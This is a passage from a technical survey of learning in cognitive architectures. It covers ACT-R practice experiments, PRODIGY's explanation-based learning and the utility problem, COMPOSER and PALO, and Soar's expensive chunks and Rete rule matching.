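Gradual learning has its own drawbacks. In one of Taatgen's demonstrations, a model learned to add from instructions. It acquired the general rule he wanted in a few trials when its memory held a single addition fact, but it needed hundreds of trials when its memory held facts up to 3 + 3. Sometimes, with the larger set of facts, it learned a separate rule for each sum instead.

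### Speed-up with practice

Taatgen and Lee compared their air traffic model with 65 undergraduates over the first ten of the eighteen ten-minute trials the students had played. The model began with the instructions as facts and no rules specific to the game. They ran it five times with ACT-R's default settings. The number of planes it landed rose much as the students' did ($r^2$ = 0.97), and the fit for individual keystrokes was 0.87. The model also changed its approach with practice, as some people do. At first it fetched one plane and landed it before fetching the next, but once it was fast enough, it kept several waiting.

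The model landed more planes than the students in the early trials, probably because it already knew where everything was on the screen. It was also much slower at moving planes between holding levels. $r^2$ measures only how closely two curves rise and fall together, so it can be high despite such errors. Most theories of practice predict rapid improvement that levels off, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for any one of them.

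Anderson's LISP students improved abruptly. After writing FIRST, they wrote a more complex function called SECOND. The median number of errors in the form of the definition fell from two to none, and the time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96. For the argument that had confused BR, the median number of errors fell from three to none and the median time from 96 seconds to 26. The improvement is consistent with the two rules the simulation compiled, but the students could also have remembered their corrected solution and copied it.

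An experiment by McKendree and Anderson provides stronger evidence. For four days, people worked out the results of pairs of LISP functions, such as CAR applied to the result of CDR, which removes the first element of a list. Some pairs came up three times as often as others, but each function came up equally often. Two groups had opposite sets of frequent pairs, and the lists were new each time. People took 6.55 seconds on average for frequent pairs and 8.61 for rare ones. They must have learned something about the combinations, not the answers to particular problems. It could still have been a fact, such as that CAR applied to the result of CDR gives the second element.

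The same experiment tested whether the skill worked in reverse. People became faster at evaluating LISP expressions, going from 18.2 seconds to 10.0, and their accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. On tests of writing an expression to produce a given result, accuracy rose only from 71% to 74%. This supports the idea that people had learned rules, because a compiled rule works in only one direction, while facts can be used in both. The result may overstate the difference, though, since *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites a later study that found the same asymmetry but also some transfer in the reverse direction.

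They also discuss a rival theory by Gordon Logan. In his theory, people begin with a general procedure but remember the answer to each problem they solve, and eventually recall answers faster than they can compute them. Logan's theory also predicts rapid improvement that levels off. It does not easily explain the results for the LISP pairs, where the lists kept changing. For arithmetic, the two theories are hard to tell apart, because a rule that gives 7 for 3 + 4 has the same effect as remembering the answer.

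### What people say as they practise

Compilation predicts that people will stop rehearsing instructions as they become skilled, because their rules no longer retrieve those instructions. Anderson lists this loss of verbal rehearsal among the effects of proceduralization, along with fewer errors from forgetting. Anderson and colleagues likewise report that learners who talk aloud while working stop mentioning examples.

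An experiment by Singley and Anderson tested the idea without relying on what people chose to say. People edited text on a computer while memorizing facts they heard, some about an imaginary text editor and others unrelated to editing. If editing at first requires people to hold facts about the editor in mind, similar facts should interfere with it, and practice should remove the interference. Memory for the facts about the imaginary editor was poor at first and improved as people practised editing. Memory for the unrelated facts was better at the start and did not improve. General improvement at doing two things at once would have helped with both kinds of fact. However, people were also learning more about editors, which may have made descriptions of another one easier to remember.

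A practised person may be silent for other reasons too. On Logan's account, a person who recalls an answer directly has no intermediate steps to report. A practised person may also still retrieve the instructions, but too quickly to put them into words, or may no longer think them worth mentioning. Compilation in ACT-R adds a rule and leaves the original fact in memory, so a skilled person who no longer mentions an instruction may still be able to state it when asked. Anderson describes geometry students who misapplied a rule and could then explain why their use of it was wrong.

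### The water-jar effect

Practice can also keep people from noticing a better method. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar problems, people have to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 units by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that work the same way, they get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but they could just fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Many people who have had the practice overlook this shorter method, which people without the practice usually find.

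Compilation offers a simple explanation for why people who have practised a longer method miss a shorter one. The practised steps have become a rule that fires as soon as the problem appears, so people never do the search that might have found the shorter method. Anderson describes this as perfect transfer, because the old rules work as well as ever, even though they are poor for the new problem.

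He supports this view with another experiment on text editing. People used an editor called EMACS for two days, then a version with most of the keys reassigned for two days, and then the original again. On the first day with the altered keys, they were significantly slower than a group that had used EMACS throughout, but they still did much better than they had as beginners. They were not significantly slower on any other day, and when they returned to the original editor they picked up where they had left off. The old habits interfered little, perhaps because the keys no longer worked as expected, which made the problem obvious. In the water-jar task, the old method still gives the right answer, so nothing prompts people to look for another.

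However, the effect does not require compilation. Even if the pouring steps remain separate rules, each success raises the utility of the rule that starts the long method, so ACT-R would come to choose the long method over the short one. People may also take the earlier problems as a hint that the whole series has one intended solution. To show that people had compiled the method, an experiment would also have to show that they carry it out in fewer steps than before.

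## PRODIGY and the utility problem

PRODIGY, a planning program from Carnegie Mellon University, measured whether matching a new rule took more time than the rule saved, and discarded rules that did. Neither Soar nor ACT-R measures this. In *Integrating Planning and Learning*, Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) recount that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived PRODIGY to test how learning and planning performance affect each other. Minton developed its explanation-based learner, PRODIGY/EBL. In *Analyzing the Utility Problem*, a chapter of his 1988 book, he says his main motive was the observation that explanation-based learning does not always make a problem solver faster.

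### Four decisions

PRODIGY plans backwards from its goal, much as STRIPS did. *Designing an Integrated Architecture* (Carbonell, Gil and colleagues, 1990) describes four decisions it makes at each step: which node of the search tree to expand, which of that node's goals to work on, which operator to use for that goal, and which objects to apply it to. If the operator's preconditions hold, PRODIGY applies the operator to its model of the world. Otherwise the unmet preconditions become new goals.

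Veloso and colleagues use a simplified drill press as an example. The press holds one part and one drill bit at a time. Before it can drill a hole with a twist drill, it has to make a small spot with a spot drill, because the spot guides the twist drill. Suppose the goal is a hole in a part. PRODIGY chooses the operator for drilling a hole and then one of two twist drills. This creates three new goals: the part has to be in the press, the part has to have a spot, and the twist drill has to be in the press. If PRODIGY inserts the twist drill first, it has to remove the drill to make the spot and then put it back.

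PRODIGY has no built-in way to predict this. When no rule applies to a decision, it makes a quick, arbitrary choice, follows that path as far as it can, and backtracks if the path fails. Carbonell and colleagues defend this simple strategy by arguing that a planner should get its cleverness from learning. PRODIGY treats a mistake that wastes a lot of computation as a sign that a rule is missing, and tries to learn one.

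These are search-control rules, which select, reject or prefer a candidate. Each of these three actions can apply to any of four decisions, so there are twelve kinds of rule. PRODIGY applies the selection rules first and keeps only the candidates they select, or all the candidates if no selection rule applies. It then applies the rejection rules to remove candidates, and the preference rules to rank the rest. If the best candidate fails, PRODIGY tries the next. It never returns to a candidate that it has rejected or left unselected, so a wrong rejection rule can make it miss the only solution, while a wrong preference rule usually just delays finding it.

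### Learning from failure as well as success

Most earlier explanation-based problem solvers learned only from solutions, as Minton and Carbonell, in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, point out. PRODIGY keeps a record of the whole search, including the dead ends, and looks through it for four kinds of event:

- A choice led to a solution. PRODIGY learns to prefer that choice in similar situations.
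- A choice failed, because no solution was possible after it. PRODIGY learns to reject it.
- A choice undid a goal or precondition that PRODIGY had already achieved, as with the twist drill. PRODIGY learns to prefer an alternative. It doesn't learn to reject the choice, because some interference of this kind is unavoidable.
- Every choice but one failed. PRODIGY learns to select the remaining one.

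Any of these can happen at any of the four decisions, so PRODIGY has sixteen target concepts. A long search contains many such events, and PRODIGY uses heuristics to choose a few to explain.

Suppose a robot hand has two operators for lifting a block. PICK-UP takes a block from the table, and UNSTACK takes it off another block. The goal is to hold block A, which is on block B. PRODIGY chooses PICK-UP, which requires A to be on the table. The hand can put A on the table only if it is already holding A, which is the original goal, so PRODIGY abandons the path.

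To learn from this failure, PRODIGY starts with the general concept of an operator that fails and makes it more specific until it can test the conditions directly:

1. An operator fails if one of its preconditions does not hold and PRODIGY cannot achieve it.
2. PICK-UP requires block *x* to be on the table. It therefore fails if *x* is not on the table and PRODIGY cannot put it there.
3. Putting *x* on the table requires holding *x*, which is the goal itself. PICK-UP therefore fails whenever *x* is not on the table.

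The resulting rule rejects PICK-UP if the goal is to hold a block that is not on the table. The other blocks do not appear in the rule, so it works for a tower of any height. This leaves UNSTACK as the only operator, and PRODIGY can also learn to select it when the block is on another block.

Minton called this procedure explanation-based specialization. Zito-Wolf explains that it gives the same results as the usual method of generalizing a proof, but the rule's correctness is easier to see because each step only narrows the original concept. The procedure needs a theory of the planner as well as of the domain. In the example, PICK-UP fails partly because PRODIGY gives up when a goal leads back to itself.

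Unlike Soar's chunks, these rules are accessible to the rest of the system, and Carbonell and colleagues list this as one way PRODIGY differs from other architectures.

### Compression and measurement

A rule taken straight from an explanation can be long and slow to match. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation Based Learning*, therefore added a second stage, compression, which rewrites the conditions in a simpler form. Suppose a rule requires that block *x* is on another block and that *x* is not on the table. PRODIGY can drop the second condition as redundant, but only if someone has supplied the fact that a block can be in only one place at a time. PRODIGY also merges rules that have the same conclusion, which can turn several narrow rules into a more general one.

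In the third stage, PRODIGY measures each rule while it solves further problems. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the principle that the total benefit of applying a rule must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give Minton's formula:

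$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency}) - \text{average match cost}.$$

The average savings are the search time the rule saves, on average, when it applies. The application frequency is the proportion of tests in which the rule applies. PRODIGY incurs the match cost every time it tests the rule.

For example, a rule might save 200 milliseconds when it applies but apply in only 5% of tests, for an average saving of 10 milliseconds per test. If matching it takes 12 milliseconds, the rule slows PRODIGY by an average of 2 milliseconds per test. If compression cuts the match time to 4 milliseconds, the rule saves a net 6 milliseconds per test. It then breaks even if it applies in 2% of tests, down from 6% before compression.

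The same rule can therefore be worth keeping for one set of problems and harmful for another, even if it is correct for both.

PRODIGY can measure a rule's match cost directly, but the savings are harder to measure because PRODIGY cannot time the paths that the rule stops it from exploring. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) describes how PRODIGY/EBL estimates the savings from the single example that produced the rule, and adds that estimate to the rule's credit each time the rule applies. When the total match cost exceeds the total credit, PRODIGY deletes the rule. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

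### Minton's experiments

Minton tested PRODIGY on block stacking, a version of the STRIPS world of robots and rooms, and job-shop scheduling, which assigns jobs to machines. A paper on the results, *Quantitative results concerning the utility of explanation-based learning*, won a best-paper award at the main American AI conference in 1988.

Each experiment had three phases. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. In a settling phase, it learned no new rules but continued to measure and discard the old ones. Minton then tested it on problems of gradually increasing complexity. He generated the problems at random, with settings that controlled their complexity.

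Zito-Wolf reports that the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster across all the problems, close to the result with hand-written rules. Minton also found that PRODIGY's performance depended heavily on both compression and utility evaluation. Explanation alone was therefore not enough, even though every rule it produced was correct.

The size of the speed-up is puzzling. A good control rule reduces the number of choices at each step, so its benefit should grow rapidly with the length of the solution. If rules reduce the branching factor from 3 to 2, the number of paths falls by a factor of about 58 for a ten-step solution and about 3,300 for a twenty-step one. Zito-Wolf expected a pattern like this but could not find it clearly in Minton's graphs, although individual examples in the book showed it. He could not tell whether the cause was the tests, the way Minton presented the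 data, or PRODIGY itself. A twofold or threefold speed-up could also depend on details of the implementation, such as how efficiently PRODIGY matches rules, so it is difficult to predict from these results how it would do on larger problems.

Minton also compared control rules with macro-operators (macros), and the control rules did better in two of the three domains. Chaudhry and Holder point out that if a macro fails to reach the goal, the planner falls back on single operators and may repeat much of the same search. Two macros that begin with the same operator also share many preconditions, which the planner may test twice.

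Zito-Wolf considered macros and control rules complementary, since a macro shortens the path to a solution while a control rule reduces the number of paths to consider. He also thought that PRODIGY's design put macros at a disadvantage. PRODIGY needs a preference at every step to follow a macro, and the conditions for each preference are hard to state without referring to the macro in progress. Soar's Eight Puzzle chunks worked well under a similar constraint, perhaps partly because of the puzzle's symmetries.

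Most of the useful rules came from failures and goal interactions, but Zito-Wolf found this inconclusive as evidence that learning from failure works better than learning from success. PRODIGY learned from a successful choice only if it contributed to solving the whole problem, whereas it had fewer restrictions on learning from failures. Minton also did not report how many rules of each kind PRODIGY had generated before it began discarding them, so successes may have produced worse rules or just fewer of them. Zito-Wolf suggested testing each kind of learning by itself.

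### Chosen problems and hand-written simplifications

Minton chose and ordered the training problems so that they gradually became harder, because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple problems. Complex problems tended to produce rules that were too specific to be useful. Zito-Wolf objected that a system in ordinary use may get few problems, and that the simple ones may not come first.

Minton tested the rules on other problems, so his choice of training problems does not invalidate the speed-up. But the results show only what PRODIGY can learn from well-chosen training problems. In a later experiment, described below, Gratch and DeJong drew the training problems at random, and PRODIGY/EBL sometimes made the planner slower.

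A person also had to write the simplifications that compression used for each domain. Minton's results show that PRODIGY needed them, but Zito-Wolf notes that Minton did not quantify how much it depended on such knowledge. Writing down that a block can be in only one place is much easier than writing good control rules, so this help does not make the learning trivial. But it does mean that the learned rules compared with hand-written ones were themselves learned with some human help.

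### Recursive explanations

Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argued that PRODIGY's success depended on the domains in which Minton had tested it. PRODIGY learns well where it can find nonrecursive explanations of its own behaviour. An explanation is recursive if it derives a condition from another instance of the same kind of condition.

To lift the bottom block of a tower of three, the robot must first remove the top block and then the middle one. An explanation of why this plan succeeded includes clearing the middle block as a step towards clearing the bottom one. The rule PRODIGY learns from it mentions two blocks above the one to be lifted, so it does not cover a tower of four. PRODIGY would need another rule, with more conditions to match, for each taller tower. The rule that rejects PICK-UP does not need a separate version for each height, because its explanation ends as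 soon as PRODIGY returns to the goal of holding the same block.

According to Zito-Wolf, Etzioni's theory explains why PRODIGY had learned more from failures than from successes. Explanations of success tend to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure. If so, failure is a better source of rules only in domains where this pattern holds.

The theory also predicted that a program could sometimes learn equally good rules without solving any problems. Etzioni built such a program, STATIC, which analyzes the descriptions of the operators in advance. Without trying PICK-UP, it could determine that the operator will fail for a block that is not on the table. STATIC matched PRODIGY/EBL's performance in each of Minton's domains. A year later, Etzioni (1991) reported in *STATIC* that the program acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL and sped up PRODIGY by up to three times as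 much. He also derived a condition under which STATIC's rules guarantee that planning time grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the problem's size.

STATIC resembles a partial evaluator, but it relies on nonrecursive explanations and so has a natural place to stop. Its success is strong evidence that Minton's training problems supplied no knowledge missing from the domain descriptions.

Training problems can still show which situations are common, which STATIC cannot determine from the operators alone. If a kind of problem almost never occurs, a rule for it takes time at every test and rarely saves any. Pérez and Etzioni combined the two approaches in *DYNAMIC*. Their program uses training problems to find out where PRODIGY needs a rule, then uses STATIC's methods to work out what the rule should be. When some kinds of problem were much more common than others, DYNAMIC was almost four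 times as effective as STATIC. In Minton's domains, its rules were nearly three times as effective as those of PRODIGY/EBL, and it needed only a fraction of the training problems. Because DYNAMIC's explanations don't follow the details of one particular search, a complicated training problem need not lead to an overly specific rule.

### Rules that change one another's value

Minton's formula assigns a utility to each rule separately, but the value of a rule depends on which other rules the planner has. Suppose two rules both reject the same dead end, which takes 200 milliseconds to explore. Each rule applies in 10% of tests and takes 8 milliseconds to match. Either rule alone saves an average of 20 milliseconds per test, for a net gain of 12. Together they still save only 20 milliseconds but take 16 to match, so the net gain falls to 4 and the planner is 8 milliseconds slower per test than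 with one rule.

PRODIGY/EBL could miss this because it credits each rule with a fixed saving whenever the rule applies. Zito-Wolf notes that PRODIGY can also make the opposite error and underrate good rules, because ineffective rules can dilute the savings it attributes to the good ones. ULS, a program described in *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge*, approached the problem by searching among whole sets of rules, guided by their utility.

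A similar problem arises when a learned rule overlaps with the rules it came from. *Incorporating Redundant Learned Rules*, by Greiner and Likuski, analyzes this problem in a system that answers questions from stored facts. In their example, the system starts with the rules that a parent is a guardian and that a father is a parent. After using both to establish that someone is a child's guardian, it learns that a father is a guardian. It can then look directly for a fact about the father, but if it finds none, it may go back to the original two rules and look for the same fact again.

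Greiner and Likuski proved that keeping both the new rule and the original route to the same fact is never efficient, even for the kind of question that produced the rule. Most explanation-based systems keep both, and most try the new rule first. In Greiner and Likuski's example, this made the system slower on average than it was without the rule. If the system instead removes the duplicate route and chooses the best order, a rule learned directly from an answer cannot slow it down. This result holds only for a single kind of question and a set of rules that initially has no redundancy. In general, deciding whether and where to add a rule is computationally intractable, although they found fast methods for some special cases.

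### COMPOSER

Gratch and DeJong built COMPOSER to add only rules that probably make the planner faster. They define the utility of a planner as the negative of its average planning time. If problem *p* occurs with probability Pr(*p*) and takes the planner *P* a time of Cost(*P*, *p*), then

$$U(P)=-\sum_p \text{Cost}(P,p)\,\Pr(p).$$

The incremental utility of a rule is the change in *U* from adding it to the planner. It depends on the rules the planner already has, so if two rules reject the same dead end, the second one added would have negative incremental utility.

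COMPOSER uses PRODIGY's planner and learner but changes how it evaluates the rules:

1. It solves a randomly drawn training problem with the rules it has adopted so far, and adds any newly learned rules to a list of candidates.
2. While solving the problem, it matches the candidates but does not act on them.
3. Afterwards, it finds the parts of the search that each candidate would have prevented. The time spent there, minus the time spent matching the candidate, is the rule's incremental utility on that problem.
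4. It averages these values over successive problems and discards a candidate once the average is reliably negative.
5. If the average is reliably positive for one or more candidates, it adopts the best of them. It then discards the statistics for the others, because the planner has changed, and continues with the next problem.

The candidates do not affect the search, so COMPOSER can time the dead ends they would have prevented instead of relying on an estimate from one example. Candidates also cannot distort one another's results. However, COMPOSER has to match all the candidates during training without benefiting from them.

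To decide whether an average is reliable, COMPOSER uses a statistical test that adjusts the number of problems to the variation in the results. After *n* problems, let $\bar X$ be the rule's average incremental utility and *V* the standard deviation, with a small correction. COMPOSER makes its decision when

$$n > a^2\left(\frac{V}{\bar X}\right)^2,$$

where *a* depends on the required confidence and is about 1.64 for 90%. If a rule saves an average of 60 milliseconds per problem with a standard deviation of 300, COMPOSER needs 68 problems. If the standard deviation is 120, it needs only 11. A rule that occasionally saves a great deal of time therefore takes longer to prove its worth than one that saves the same amount steadily.

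COMPOSER guarantees that each rule it adopts is likely to reduce the average planning time, but the rule may still slow down many individual problems. The chosen error rate is also approximate, and the overall risk of adopting a harmful rule can be higher when COMPOSER tests many candidates, because more of them may look good by luck. The guarantee also assumes that later problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Deliberately starting training with easy problems, as Minton did, would violate that assumption.

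### PALO and the price of a stronger guarantee

Russell Greiner and his colleagues developed a similar method called PALO, for "probably approximately locally optimal", which also improves the planner one change at a time. PALO keeps the total probability of making any harmful change within a limit the user sets. It stops learning when, with high probability, none of the available changes would improve the planner by more than a small amount. A different combination of rules might still be much better. Holder and Chaudhry note in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning* that finding the best set is usually intractable, even when the distribution of problems is known.

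PALO needs many more example problems than COMPOSER because its test allows for the most a rule could save on one problem, even if the actual savings vary little. Doubling that maximum quadruples the number of examples PALO needs.

Gratch and DeJong compared the methods in Minton's robot domain and two others, AB-WORLD and BIN-WORLD. They chose the latter two because earlier studies had found that learning could be harmful there, which made the comparison a hard test for PRODIGY/EBL. They trained each system on 100 random problems, had it solve 100 others, and repeated the procedure eight times with new problems. All the systems used PRODIGY's learner to generate rules and differed only in which rules they adopted.

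COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in all three domains after this training. In BIN-WORLD it did so by adopting no rules, since none of the available ones seemed to help. PALO adopted no rules within 100 problems in any domain, so Gratch and DeJong let it continue until it adopted its first rule or reached 10,000 problems. After this extra training, it did better than COMPOSER in AB-WORLD but took much longer to learn.

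They also tested Etzioni's idea by adopting every rule that came from a nonrecursive explanation. This gave the slowest planner in every domain. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, and a single nonrecursive rule caused most of the slowdown in BIN-WORLD. Filtering out recursive rules and then applying PRODIGY's utility measurement helped in AB-WORLD, but in BIN-WORLD the planner was still slower than with no learning. The experiment is weaker evidence against STATIC itself, which generates its own rules and may generate better ones.

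COMPOSER has difficulty with preference rules. A rejection rule only removes parts of a search that the planner has already carried out, so COMPOSER can add up the time the rule would have saved. A preference rule may send the planner down a path it has never tried, and COMPOSER can't tell how long that path takes without searching it. Gratch and DeJong therefore switched off preference rules for every system in AB-WORLD and the robot domain. PRODIGY/EBL was faster without them in both domains, so this did not handicap it. But switching them off complicates the comparison between learning from success and learning from failure, because PRODIGY learns preferences from goal interactions as well as from successes.

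Holder and Chaudhry questioned whether such careful testing was necessary. Their program kept every rule it learned, counted how often each one had been useful, and tried the one with the highest count first. They measured the number of matching operations needed to solve a separate set of problems. In a sentence-parsing domain, this number was lowest after four training problems and then rose steadily as the program learned more. In an artificial domain, it was lowest after three. When all the problems involved building towers of two blocks, one training problem was enough, and further training did no harm because it produced no new rules.

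These results suggest that a program could avoid much of the utility problem by stopping learning early. However, Holder and Chaudhry found the best stopping point by repeatedly solving the test problems, and they acknowledge that this only moves the need for many problems from training to testing. Their domains were also small, with 8 to 45 rules. COMPOSER and PALO do not determine how much training is worthwhile either, since neither compares the time spent learning with the time it will later save. A planner that will solve only a few more problems may be better off not learning, even if every rule it could adopt would speed it up.

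## Expensive chunks and the cost of matching rules

Learned rules can slow a system down in two ways. A single rule may take more time to match than it saves, and Soar's researchers call such a rule an expensive chunk. Or each rule may match quickly, but the system may have so many that matching them all takes a long time, which researchers call the average growth effect.

PRODIGY discarded rules that took more time to match than they saved. Soar kept every chunk it learned, so its researchers looked for ways to make matching faster.

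### How Rete stores partial matches

Soar matches its rules with the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy published in 1982. At that time, the programs that used it had from a few hundred to more than a thousand patterns to match. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, illustrates the algorithm with a rule that looks for a stack of blocks to the left of a red block. The rule has three conditions:

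1. *x* is on *y*.
2. *y* is to the left of *z*.
3. *z* is red.

Suppose block B1 rests on both B2 and B3, which stand on the table. B2 is to the left of B3, B3 is to the left of B4, and B1 and B3 are red. Rete first sorts these facts by the condition they could satisfy. Four facts are about what is on what, two are about what is to the left of what, and two are about what is red.

Rete then joins the facts, one condition at a time. Two combinations, called partial matches or tokens, satisfy the first two conditions. In the first, B1 is on B2, which is to the left of B3. In the second, B1 is on B3, which is to the left of B4. Only the first satisfies the third condition, because B3 is red and B4 is not, so the rule matches once.

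Rete keeps the other partial match too. If someone paints B4 red, Rete compares this new fact with the stored partial matches and finds a second complete match without rechecking the first two conditions. Rules that begin with the same conditions share their partial matches. This saves a lot of work when only a few facts change at a time.

In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) found that Soar takes roughly the same time on each partial match. The number of partial matches is therefore a reasonable measure of the work needed to match a rule, and it doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

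### How partial matches multiply

Suppose a rule looks for a route of five links through a grid in which every point has four neighbours. There are 4 ways to match the first link, 16 ways to match the first two, and up to $4^5$ = 1,024 ways to match all five. In general, if each of *D* conditions can match in *B* ways, all of them together can match in up to $B^D$ ways.

Search-control rules can direct Soar's deliberation to a promising move and let it skip the rest. They don't affect the matcher, which always searches for every possible way to match a rule. Tambe and colleagues note that matching a single chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm is fast for every chunk.

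In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom counted the partial matches for a rule Soar had learned from a grid problem. As the matcher followed the route link by link, the number grew from 4 to 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and 3,989. Only 225 of these ended at the goal.

### Fewer steps but more time

Tambe and colleagues measured how chunking affected Soar's performance on eight small tasks. They counted the rule actions Soar carried out before and after learning, and measured how long it spent on matching for each action.

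| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.16 |
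| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer crossing a river | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.04 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, but in four of them Soar spent at least as much time matching rules as before. In the magic square task, where Soar arranges numbers so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum, five chunks made matching four times slower.

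Expensive chunks were uncommon. Tambe and colleagues found only these four cases among several dozen Soar tasks, although three more were identified later. Expensive chunks could also be worse than the table shows, because the researchers had to shrink the four tasks to make them feasible after chunking. For example, they used two queens on a nine-square board instead of a full-sized chess problem.

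Expensive chunks had 23 conditions on average and the others had 18, which explained only a small part of the difference in matching time. The order of the conditions mattered more. With the best possible order, Soar spent a half to a third as long on each action in the four tasks with expensive chunks, but finding that order could take an hour for a single rule. Even then, these chunks took more work to match than most of the others.

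### One value for each attribute

Soar describes objects by attributes and values, and an attribute can have several values at once. For instance, a point on a grid may have an attribute *connected* whose values are its four neighbours, so a condition that tests this attribute can match in four ways. Tambe and colleagues concluded that multi-valued attributes were a main reason partial matches multiplied, and proposed allowing only one value for each attribute.

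Under this restriction, a grid point has separate attributes for the neighbours above, below, to the left and to the right. A set of blocks becomes a list in which each block points to the next. Tambe and colleagues also changed chunking so that preferences could not multiply the matches. Each condition can then match in only one way, apart from a small allowance for substates. As a result, the work of matching grows only in proportion to the number of conditions.

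They had considered discarding expensive chunks instead, as PRODIGY did. But Soar cannot examine its own rules, and they did not want to build in a fixed procedure that might discard or interrupt a rule at the wrong moment. For example, if Soar stopped matching after a time limit, it might cut off the rule that an agent needed to control a device in an emergency.

The restriction makes chunks less general. Suppose Soar finds a route of four steps on the grid, considering four moves at each step, which makes 16 partial matches. If Soar uses *connected*, the chunk applies to any two points joined by a route of four steps, and matching it produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. If each attribute has one value, the chunk describes a particular route, such as up, right, up, right. It needs four partial matches but works only for a destination two rows up and two columns to the right.

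Soar needs 25 of these narrow chunks to cover the same destinations as the general one. Together they produce 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the general chunk. The general chunk produces more because it matches all 256 four-step routes, although they lead to only 25 points and Soar needs just one route to each. The difference grows quickly with distance. For eight-step routes, the general chunk produces 87,380 partial matches and the 81 narrow ones produce 648.

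The advantage disappears when only one route leads to each destination, as in a tree whose branches never rejoin. Soar then needs a separate chunk for every endpoint, and once it has learned them all, matching them takes as much work as matching the general chunk. Even so, the work increases gradually as Soar encounters new cases, whereas a single general chunk can add it all at once.

Tambe and colleagues compared total run times, in seconds, for the four tasks with expensive chunks:

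| Task | Several values: before | Several values: after | Chunks | One value: before | One value: after | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 28.7 | 34.6 | 11 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 86 |
| Two queens | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Grid | 23.4 | 12.7 | 17 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 142 |
| Magic square | 13.9 | 18.7 | 5 | 12.6 | 2.7 | 5 |

With one value per attribute, learning made Soar at least three times faster in every task. Two of the four tasks needed no extra chunks, and the other two needed about eight times as many. The narrow chunks were still much more general than stored answers. Tambe and colleagues estimated that to choose between moves in every position of a simplified Eight Puzzle, Soar would need 5 general chunks or 60 narrow ones, but about 8 million if it learned each case separately.

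These figures leave out the time Soar spent learning the extra chunks, and the researchers chose the problems it learned from. So they also gave Soar 20 random Eight Puzzle problems and included the learning time. With one value per attribute, Soar made more decisions but solved every problem faster.

The restriction also makes programs harder to write. A rule can no longer examine all the members of a set at once, so Soar has to go through them one by one until it has learned chunks for doing so. Converting R1-Soar, which configured computers, took only about two days, but that program had just four such sets and no expensive chunks. The other tests used only small puzzles, so they provide little evidence about how difficult the restriction would be in a large program that relies on sets.

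### Where learning adds cost

Kim and Rosenbloom wanted to avoid expensive rules without restricting what a program could represent. They called a rule expensive if using it took more computation than the reasoning from which Soar had learned it, and they looked for the points in learning where the extra computation arose. Their version of Soar used a more standard form of explanation-based learning instead of chunking. They divided learning into five transformations and made the result of each one runnable, so that they could count its partial matches.

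In their example, a robot could reach point C from point A by moving right twice. One rule proposed moves to neighbouring points, a search-control rule preferred moving right, a third rule carried out the move, and a fourth recognized the goal.

| Stage | Partial matches |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 16 |
| Remove rule firings that did not contribute to the result | 16 |
| Remove search-control rules | 20 |
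| Regress the goal through the explanation | 20 |
| Merge the rules into one | 22 |
| Put all the conditions in a single list | 16 |

Removing unnecessary rule firings and regressing the goal can never add partial matches. The other three transformations can.

Learning systems remove search-control rules to make the learned rule more general. This can produce a chunk that gives the wrong recommendation, as the soup container example showed, or a correct rule that is slow to match. The preference for moving right had kept the robot on a single path. Without it, matching the learned rule means checking every neighbour at every step, so matching time can grow exponentially with the length of the route, even if the original reasoning went straight to the goal.

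Merging the rules loses the benefit of working memory storing each fact only once. In the example, the rules for two moves matched in six ways but led to only four different points, so separate rules would add just four facts. A merged rule does not create these facts, so it carries all six partial matches forward.

Putting all the conditions in one list can force the matcher to repeat work. Suppose one rule finds five places connected to A, another finds four places close to A, and a third pairs up the results. The first rule needs 10 partial matches, the second needs 8, and the third needs 25, for a total of 43. With a single list, the matcher has to search for close places again for each connected place, or for connected places again for each close one. Kim and Rosenbloom tried three orders, which took 48, 50 and 64 partial matches. In the robot example, this last transformation happened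 to lower the total, and a better order would have reduced it to 6.

An earlier experiment by Kim and Rosenbloom measured the effect of listing a rule's conditions in a single sequence on its own. Grid problems took 0.46 seconds on average without learning. They took 1.42 seconds with learned rules that kept the search control but used a single list, and 0.34 seconds when the rules also kept the structure of the original reasoning.

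### A bound on the cost of a rule

Kim and Rosenbloom changed the learning method to keep the information it had been discarding. Their version includes search-control rules in the explanation, combines partial matches that would have produced the same fact, and groups the conditions as they were grouped in the original reasoning. They also had to extend Rete to match these more complicated rules.

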